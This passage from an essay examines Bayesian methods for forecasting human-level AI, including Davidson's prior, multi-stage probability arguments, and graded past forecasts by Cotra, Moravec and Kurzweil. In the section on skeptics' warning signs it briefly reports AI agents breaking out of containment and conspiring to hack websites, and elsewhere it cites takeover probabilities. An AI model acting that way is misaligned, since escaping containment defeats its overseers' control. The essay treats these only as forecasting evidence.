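The last column is misleading because it gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as 2019. If we weight each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to 139 trials, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 3.1%.

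With a starting probability as low as 1/300, the long record of failure changes the forecast little. In 1956, the chance of success within 16 years would have been 5.1%, and after 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 is still 4.2%. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 1% because "they've been trying for ages, so it won't happen soon" is therefore relying mostly on a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

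Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have worked on AI, the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system so far, the estimate rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing fast in 2020, so many more trials would take place by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate, which initially gives the three definitions equal weight, is 8%, falling to 1% with pessimistic choices and rising to 18% with optimistic ones. For 2100 it is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

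### What this prior can be used for

These figures are about dates. On feasibility itself, Davidson's central estimate simply assumes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and the pessimistic one assumes 20%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure raise that 20% only to 23%. Someone who accepts the central figure should start the benchmark example at 0.9 instead of 0.5. A single pass then raises the probability of feasibility to 0.95 instead of 0.69.

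The version based on computing power, which gives 15%, already includes hardware growth, so a person who starts from it can't also count faster computers as new evidence about the date. Only the calendar-year version, which gives 4%, leaves out all the indicators.

Leaving out other evidence gives odd results if it is never added back. When Davidson assumes that nobody builds AGI by the end of 2025, the estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. AI went from GPT-3 to a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad between 2020 and 2025, but in the framework those years count as failures to build AGI, like any others. Davidson lists this as a weakness and expects people to adjust the prior for other evidence.

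The adjustment can be very large. In a comparison of forecasts, Epoch AI puts the median date from Davidson's prior after 2100. Davidson's 2023 model draws on computing trends and allows for AI speeding up its own development. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives that model's median as 2043 and suggests even that is late. Two people who share the prior can therefore reach dates decades apart, depending on how they weigh the indicators.

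### Seven successes and nine abilities

Lara and colleagues calculated the 83% in 2019 by combining indicators. They used seven AI successes: Deep Blue at chess, a DeepMind program that found an unexpected strategy in the Atari game Breakout, AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Go, Libratus at poker, EQP's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, and Watson's win on the quiz show Jeopardy!. They also listed nine abilities that a general AI should have, including problem solving, learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. They gave each ability a starting probability of 0.5 and updated it with Bayes' formula once for each success.

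They published the resulting probabilities without the likelihoods behind them, but one can work backwards from each change in the odds. For problem solving, the ratios come out like this:

| Success | Probability afterwards | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| Breakout | 0.958 | 4 |
| AlphaGo | 0.992 | 5.7 |
| AlphaZero | 0.9991 | 9 |
| Libratus | 0.99985 | 5.7 |
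| EQP | 0.999997 | about 50 |
| Watson | 0.999997 | 1 |

Lara and colleagues assigned these likelihoods by hand, and they don't explain why EQP's proof should count fifty to one in favor of the hypothesis while Watson's win should not count as evidence at all. The hypothesis is also unclear. If "problem solving" means solving some hard problems, Deep Blue proved the hypothesis true in 1997. If it means solving the range of problems that people can solve, a ratio of 5.7 for Deep Blue makes sense only if a narrow program would probably have lost, but Deep Blue was a narrow program and it won.

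The second fault is that Lara and colleagues multiplied the ratios as if the successes were independent. The product of the seven ratios is about 330,000 to 1, which raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.999997. They cite the philosopher Alan Chalmers on the diminishing returns from evidence of one kind, and so they use Deep Blue to represent every game that requires only calculation. But they counted AlphaZero separately from its predecessor AlphaGo, and six of their seven successes are games.

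Finally, the 83% is the average of the nine abilities. An average of 0.83 means that one should expect a machine to achieve about seven and a half of the nine, which is different from an 83% chance of achieving all of them. If a general AI needs all nine, and they are independent, one has to multiply:

0.923 × 0.999997 × 0.999 × 0.9998 × 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14

The last three factors cause nearly all of the reduction. Two of them are still at 0.5 because Lara and colleagues had no evidence about those abilities. The abilities probably aren't independent, since whatever lets a machine learn well may also help it to be creative, so 14% may be too low. But the probability of having all nine can't exceed the probability of having any single one, so on their figures it is at most 50%, however the abilities are related.

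Averaging also hid how pessimistic the starting point was. If nine independent abilities each have a probability of 50%, their average is 50%, but the chance of having all nine is 1 in 512. Starting from an even chance of general AI would have required a probability of about 93% for each ability.

### When one indicator makes another more probable

To combine two pieces of evidence correctly, one has to ask how probable the second is once the first is known:

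P(E1, E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H)

Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios is safe when E1 makes no difference to the probability of E2, both if H is true and if it is false. Otherwise the two indicators are dependent. In the extreme case, the second adds nothing to the first, as when two newspapers print the same agency report.

Hardware growth and benchmark gains are dependent in this way, because developers use faster hardware to train models that score higher. As an invented example, suppose that computing power has an even chance of growing fast, whether or not human-level AI is feasible (H). If it grows fast, benchmark scores rise with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.7 if H is false. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. For someone who doesn't know whether computing power grew fast, rising scores have a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.40, or about 1.6. For someone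 who already knows that it did, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, because fast hardware would probably have raised scores even if H were false. The two trends therefore shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

Dependence between indicators can also make evidence stronger. In the benchmark example, a clean audit raises the likelihood ratio of a pass from 2.3 to 9, even though the audit by itself is no evidence of feasibility.

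### Three successes that share an assumption

Suppose now that machines pass three benchmarks, and that all three depend on the same K, for example that success on exam questions carries over to other work. With the same numbers as for a single benchmark (if K is true, a pass has probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on H, and if K is false, 0.8), 1,000 such situations come out like this:

| Situation | Cases | Cases where machines pass all three |
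|---|---|---|
| H true, K true | 300 | 218.7 |
| H false, K true | 300 | 0.3 |
| H true, K false | 200 | 102.4 |
| H false, K false | 200 | 102.4 |

Taking K for granted leaves 218.7 cases where H is true and 0.3 where it is false, so the probability of H is 0.9986. Someone who is unsure about K has to count all 423.8 cases. H is true in 321.1 of them, so its probability is 0.76.

The first pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.26, the second 1.25 and the third only 1.10, because each pass makes it more likely that a machine without general ability would also pass the next test. Even ten passes would raise the probability only to 0.85. These figures are on the high side, because the calculation assumes that a shortcut that works on one test might fail on another. If a machine that passes one test by a shortcut always passes the others, three passes give a probability of 0.70, hardly more than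 one pass does.

If each test instead depends on its own K, and the three assumptions are independent, every pass has the full ratio of 2.26, and three passes raise the probability to 0.92. Two passes are enough to reach 0.84, which takes nine when the tests share an assumption.

New evidence is worth more when it depends on different assumptions from the evidence we already have. People who know that machines win at chess, Go and poker learn little from a win at another board game, because these results all share the same weakness. They can learn more from a smaller success at paid freelance work. They can also learn more from a brain model that correctly predicts which neurons will fire, since that result could be sound even if every benchmark were faulty.

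A practical way to do this is to group the indicators by the assumption K that each one needs, then work out a single likelihood ratio for each group. The number of groups usually matters more than the number of indicators.

### Ten steps to a small number

Multiplying can just as easily make a probability too small. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy contest whose definition of AGI was much stricter than human-level AI. The systems had to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work, set the limit at $25 an hour, and required the machines to be in use at scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person but too expensive to run widely wouldn't count.

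They broke the event into ten steps and estimated the probability of each on the condition that the earlier ones succeed:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
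| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Even if every step had a probability of 80%, the product would be only 11%.

The 16% for running costs lowers the result the most. It comes from an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that AGI might need 10,000 times more or less computation than the brain, and expect hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient.

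They agree that AGI is possible and think that even the strict version is rather likely by 2100. Of their ten steps, inventing the algorithms is the closest to human-level AI, and they give it a 60% chance of happening by 2043.

### Conditional probabilities are hard to imagine

The probability that ten things all happen is the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability assumes that the earlier things have happened. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people rarely manage to estimate probabilities this way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, because a candidate who had passed four stages was evidently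 stronger than Silver had thought.

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if progress is fast and 45% if it is slow. Each step then has a 70% chance overall, and multiplying ten factors of 70% gives 2.8%. But the probability that all ten succeed is 30%, almost all of it from the case where progress is fast. Multiplying gives 30% only if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, which makes it 70% for the first step, 79% for the second, 86% for the third and 95% for the tenth. Few people would assign 95% to a hard step in an unfamiliar technology.

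In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds the same problem in an argument about whether AI will destroy humanity, in which disaster requires four safeguards to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. But some ways of overseeing AI rely on other AI systems and work only if those systems are safe, so one safeguard partly depends on another. Taking this into account raises the last safeguard's chance of failing to 75% and the chance of disaster to 9.4%.

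Yudkowsky also points out that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list produces a smaller answer. In Grossi's example, adding "some other safeguard" at 50% halves the 6.25% chance, and if that entry turns out to contain four separate safeguards at 50% each, the chance drops to 0.39%.

Splitting a goal into parts doesn't have to lower its probability. Davidson also modeled AGI as a hundred independent achievements, keeping its overall chance in the first century of research at 25%. The probability of success by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because a project with many parts is very unlikely to finish early, so more of its chance falls in later decades. This model assumes only that at least one part was unfinished in 2020.

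Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post defended multiplying the probabilities of stages. One recalled that the top forecasters in a large forecasting tournament did it all the time. The method seems useful when the list of steps is short, every step is necessary, and the forecaster has seen similar sequences before.

### Steps that can make up for each other

Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology fails only if every way of making it work fails. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several methods of producing material for a bomb. Each might well have failed, but the project needed only one to succeed. Gwern accepts arguments based on a chain of required steps when a law of physics blocks every route or when all routes pass through the same bottleneck.

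In a related objection under the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Paul Christiano argued that progress on one step can make up for a shortfall on another. Much better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI can do useful work with clumsy robots. The sum of five random quantities has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average. Treating each step as a separate hurdle is like mistakenly putting that chance at 1 in 32 by requiring each of the five to be above its own average.

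Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities, and the essay makes the same defence. It assumes, for example, that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's world, which raises the 46% figure well above what it would otherwise be. Conditioning also lowered some figures, because they expect AGI to make wars and regulation more likely. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover any algorithm, including alternative routes to AGI. The only technical assumption they defend at length is that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

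This answers the charge that they ignored correlation, though readers may doubt that they raised the later figures enough. It doesn't answer Christiano's objection. If five random quantities are independent, each has a conditional probability of one half of being above average, and multiplying these correctly gives a 1 in 32 chance that all five are, but all five didn't need to be above average.

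Sanders explained that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars wouldn't. He added that delays matter so much in the forecast because AGI, if it comes by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period. That is consistent, but it means that the 70% depends on the forecasters' pessimism about the earlier steps. The essay invites readers to replace any estimate with their own, but a reader who expects the algorithms by 2030 would have to change both the first line of the table and the chance of a derailment before 2043.

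Sanders also wrote that the small product comes from their uncertainty about the future. Each estimate looks modest, but their product, 0.4%, is a very confident claim, and it is only as reliable as the list of steps. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the ten steps are the wrong way to divide up the problem, and the reader would otherwise have said 25%, which is within the contest judges' range of about 10% to 45%, the correction for a flawed argument gives 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.9%, seven times the original figure.

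*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people who list alternative routes can make the opposite mistake. Ten independent routes to human-level AI with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same undiscovered idea, and any of them would work once somebody found it, the chance is still 10%.

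## Checking the method against past forecasts

People have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, which is long enough to check how well their methods worked. A forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite good reasoning, so the reasoning should be judged separately from the forecast's accuracy.

### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range and using his judgment for phrases such as "during this century".

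The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made. The usual explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. The predictions gave little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test this theory gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

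Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original sources for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of the mathematician I. J. Good, whose predicted date moved later. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away.

Even an honest forecaster could keep moving the predicted date back. If the chance of success were 3.4% every year, the median wait would always be 20 years, no matter how many years had passed without success. But the pattern does suggest that each forecast depended little on anything that had changed since the last one. If people would say "twenty years" whether or not human-level AI was getting closer, their forecast has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

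By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasts may well contain the same errors. But until someone builds human-level AI, every forecast whose date passes will fail, and the rest can't yet be judged. The database could therefore show that some forecasters had been too early, but not which forecasting method worked best.

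### A misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reported that a spreadsheet mistake had produced the paper's most striking result, that experts did no better than non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper had shown the two groups making very similar predictions, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year range.

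The public data did not record whether a person was an expert, but they did record how the person had arrived at the prediction, with eight options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave no reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. This label was on 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts, so it had apparently been used to identify them. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXItl, had counted as a non-expert, and the magazine writer Brad Darrach as an expert.

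Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though some are very small. This removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts are more accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

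### Who was in the sample

Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from this collection and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew each other from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. The contractors may simply have included the people they could find most easily. The 18 futurists also read each other's arguments, so their forecasts provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones would.

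A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never have published a date. Muehlhauser reports one from 1972, in which 67 British and American computer scientists predicted when machines would show adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the largest group may still be right.

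Some famous failed forecasts are also less damning in context. In 1970, Darrach's article in *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The complaint that researchers have been saying since the 1950s that human-level AI is twenty years away is therefore true of some well-known people but doesn't describe the field well.

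### Grading the hardware dates

Between 1971 and 1992 the collection contains only three dates, two from Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three came from extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

In 1977 Moravec suggested that hardware equivalent to the human brain might be ten years away, but in 1985 the fastest supercomputers were still 100,000 times slower than the 10¹⁴ instructions per second he later estimated for the brain. In 1993 Vinge forecast a greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but none existed by 2023.

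Kurzweil did better on hardware, since computers had passed his lower figure for the brain by 2021. His prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is harder to grade because it doesn't specify the judges or the length of the conversation, and fooling a stranger for five minutes is far easier than fooling an expert for two hours. In his 2005 book, he also expected the software to come largely from reverse engineering the brain. The programs that hold conversations today learned to do so mainly from text, so even if his date turns out to be right, he will have been wrong about where the software came from.

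Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI from biological quantities, gave a median arrival date of around 2050. Astral Codex Ten graded it in February 2026, using a review by John Crox of Davidson's later version. Both models depend on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

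Cotra's forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her big error was in algorithms. She expected them to become 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then assumed somewhat slower progress because transformative AI seemed a harder target.

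If effective compute has to grow a trillionfold from its 2020 level, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox's corrected inputs move Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was bad. That may be right, but 2030 hasn't arrived, and in this part of the grading the corrected date looks good because it agrees with what people in the field now forecast.

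In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast ten years earlier, to about 2040. Only part of the change was a response to what she had seen AI do. A large part came from lowering her bar for transformative AI. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough to transform the world, whereas she had previously pictured machines doing nearly all the work of remote employees.

The predictions of the model's critics can be checked too. Yudkowsky said that 2050 was too late, and hardly anyone now disputes that. But he also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and according to Astral Codex Ten, that had not happened by early 2026. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn has a better claim to having been right for the right reason, although he had two more years of data than Cotra did. He wrote that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and that her model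 was overconfident because it treated the rate as a single fixed number.

### Grading brain scans and benchmarks

Brain maps have improved greatly, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm. Machines learned to write, program and prove theorems without brain maps. People who took better scans as a sign that capable machines were coming were right about the outcome, but scanning contributed little to it. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan deserves more credit than the hopes it raised, because it named the worm as an early milestone, which made the lack of progress in emulation easy to see.

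Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged both of these indicators well. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain, and that he didn't expect spectacular results from this approach within a decade or two. In 1961 he had suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, describable function, which is true of today's neural networks. Shannon gave no date for any of this, which is probably one reason he is missing from lists of forecasts.

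Benchmark forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and his colleagues were wrong about what the win would mean. Superforecasters underestimated progress when they gave AI almost no chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Forecasts that extend a measured trend are easier to grade. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 170 days, and concludes that models will do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. Four years is 8.6 doublings, or a factor of nearly 400. If a month-long task takes 167 hours, the trend must have started at about 26 minutes and should have reached nearly two hours after one year, so people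 can check the forecast long before the four years are up.

Some skeptics named in advance the warning signs they expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago many people like him dismissed fears of an AI takeover, saying there would be clear warnings first. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AIs would solve major mathematics problems, perhaps even those with million-dollar prizes. By September 2026 all this had happened. Aaronson changed his mind and has little patience for people who now say they never doubted AI could do such things.

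He is right that anyone who really saw these events as the time to panic should now be much more worried. But he is recalling conversations from twenty years earlier, and nobody attached probabilities to the signs. The skeptics may also have chosen poor signs, as people did with chess.

### What working systems have settled

| Claim | Has a working system shown it? |
|---|---|
| Computers can do 10¹⁶ operations per second, Kurzweil's lower figure for the brain | Yes, by 2021 |
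| A computer can beat the world chess champion | Yes, in 1997 |
| AI can contribute new ideas to a proof that had defeated mathematicians for over a century | Yes, in 2026 |
| A wiring map is enough to emulate an animal's nervous system | No, and forty years of work on the worm count against it |
| A machine can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person | Not yet |

The last claim is still a forecast, since even the best models in Hong's November tests fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

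### One record, two forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, both know this record well but draw different conclusions from it. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

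Progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a problem that carried a million-dollar prize. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because the company uses AI in its research.

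To base his forecast on mathematics, Patel has to assume that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI has done best, and he argues that it does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands it, and a machine can find one by trying a huge number of ideas and keeping those that work. Patel grants that today's models have shown little ability to ask deep questions, but says they solved a famous problem without it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also maintains his older view that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them at ordinary jobs. His forecast therefore also depends on automated researchers finding a way to supply those abilities.

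In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, with each generation finding better algorithms for the next. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives it more than 50%.

In Tadepalli's model of software progress, a hundred times as much labor with the same compute would make progress about 13 times as fast. If the exponent on labor were 0.2 instead of 0.55, progress would be only 2.5 times as fast. We can't tell from METR's result which exponent is closer to the truth, because Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing fast.

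Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to date the arrival of an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To get from those measurements to the automation of all research, the group assumes that coding is a good guide to the rest of the job. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* calls this kind of inference "evidence mismatch" and objects that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic even as programming tasks.

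The 2030 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because the two men are forecasting different things. An AI could equal the best experts in every field years before machines had taken over all the work. The two debaters are closer on a question they both answered. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to even odds. Paul Christiano's view is also far from Erdil's. He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

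In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. Erdil and Patel agree on the direction, since anyone who gives a 2040 median for full automation assumes that people can build human-level AI.

The debaters also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo would probably expect the same, so these successes wouldn't show who is right. Full automation of AI research in 2027 is a better test, because Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not and Erdil presumably thinks it much less likely.

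### Whether to state a number

Some people think nobody should offer probabilities like these. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They discuss the chance that AI causes human extinction, and consider three ways a forecaster could justify a figure.

An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class because nothing like it has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%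 among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

A good track record wouldn't be enough to decide which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a trillion predictions to be 95% sure that the first would get a better Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

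Their objection about reference classes applies to human-level AI too, and helps explain why Davidson's estimates varied so much. They also mention forecasts based on the brain's computing power, whose assumptions they consider far more tenuous than those about asteroids. But the difficulty with tiny probabilities mostly doesn't apply, because few people put the probability of feasibility anywhere near one in a million. If unrelated claims each have an 80% chance of being true, about a dozen are usually enough to tell a forecaster who says 80% from one who says 40%.

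Claims that a machine is feasible can be scored fairly only if they include a deadline. Without one, failure to build the machine never refutes the claim, so a forecaster who assigns it a probability of 100% can never be proved wrong.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the probability and reporting ignorance beside it. His example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility, meaning what remains after removing the evidence against it, is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

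Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that something will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The probability is C / (C + N). For example, someone who has seen little evidence about feasibility might give 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, while someone who has seen a great deal might give 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. Both judgments give a probability of 75%, so the probability alone doesn't show how much evidence each person has seen.

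The method has its own weaknesses. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn concedes that the rules can produce paradoxes and that people will find these quantities as hard to estimate as probabilities. A Bayesian can also convey much of the same information by reporting how much an answer would change if a background assumption proved true or false.

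The best defense of stating numbers is that they expose assumptions, even when the numbers are wrong. Because Cotra published a figure for each input, other people could find the bad one, replace it and run the model again. They couldn't have done this if she had written only that transformative AI was probably some decades away. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* is sympathetic to using numbers in this way, but rightly argues that running made-up inputs through a model doesn't turn them into evidence.

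Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty or make the status quo more likely. Cotra's doubters were right that her model could be badly wrong, but the error made her predicted date too late.

Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that Bayes' formula can only move probability between hypotheses that somebody has thought of. He suspects that for AI the true hypothesis is often missing, which better numbers can't fix. Hardly anyone, for example, had language models among their hypotheses. He still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with alternatives such as writing scenarios, which may assume even more about how events will unfold.

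### Scoring new forecasts

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the claim fails and 0.01 if it comes true, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.95 for giving 2.3% to the Mathematical Olympiad claim, which came true. A forecast of 23% would have scored 0.59.

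A score should be compared with a baseline. Sempere mentions experts who earned a seemingly excellent score of 0.07 on 25-year forecasts of slow-moving trends in world politics. If only 7% of the events they were asked about had happened, a person who said 0% every time would have earned the same score. He warns that "predict no change" works well in stable periods but fails when something changes.

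The check begins before the result is known, when both sides write down what they expect. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, point out that surveys of dates don't reveal why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They propose asking experts for milestones and then having them draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. Each arrow makes a background assumption explicit, so other people can dispute it. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day instead of asking for a date for human-level AI, because researchers know those limits well and don't know the date.

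Suppose two people disagree about whether AI's success on computer tasks will soon carry over to paid work. They agree to forecast whether, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will do at least half the projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as a professional. One says 60% and the other 20%. If it happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.64, and an onlooker who had thought both views equally credible should give the first view a probability of 75%. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04, and the onlooker should give it 33%. The two forecasters should also agree beforehand on who judges the projects and how many attempts the agent gets.

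The record has to include every forecast, because someone who makes forty predictions could otherwise report only the five that came true. Likewise, a record of a machine's attempts at a task has to include every attempt. Publishing the raw data also helps, since Grace was able to find Armstrong and Sotala's mistake because they had published their data.
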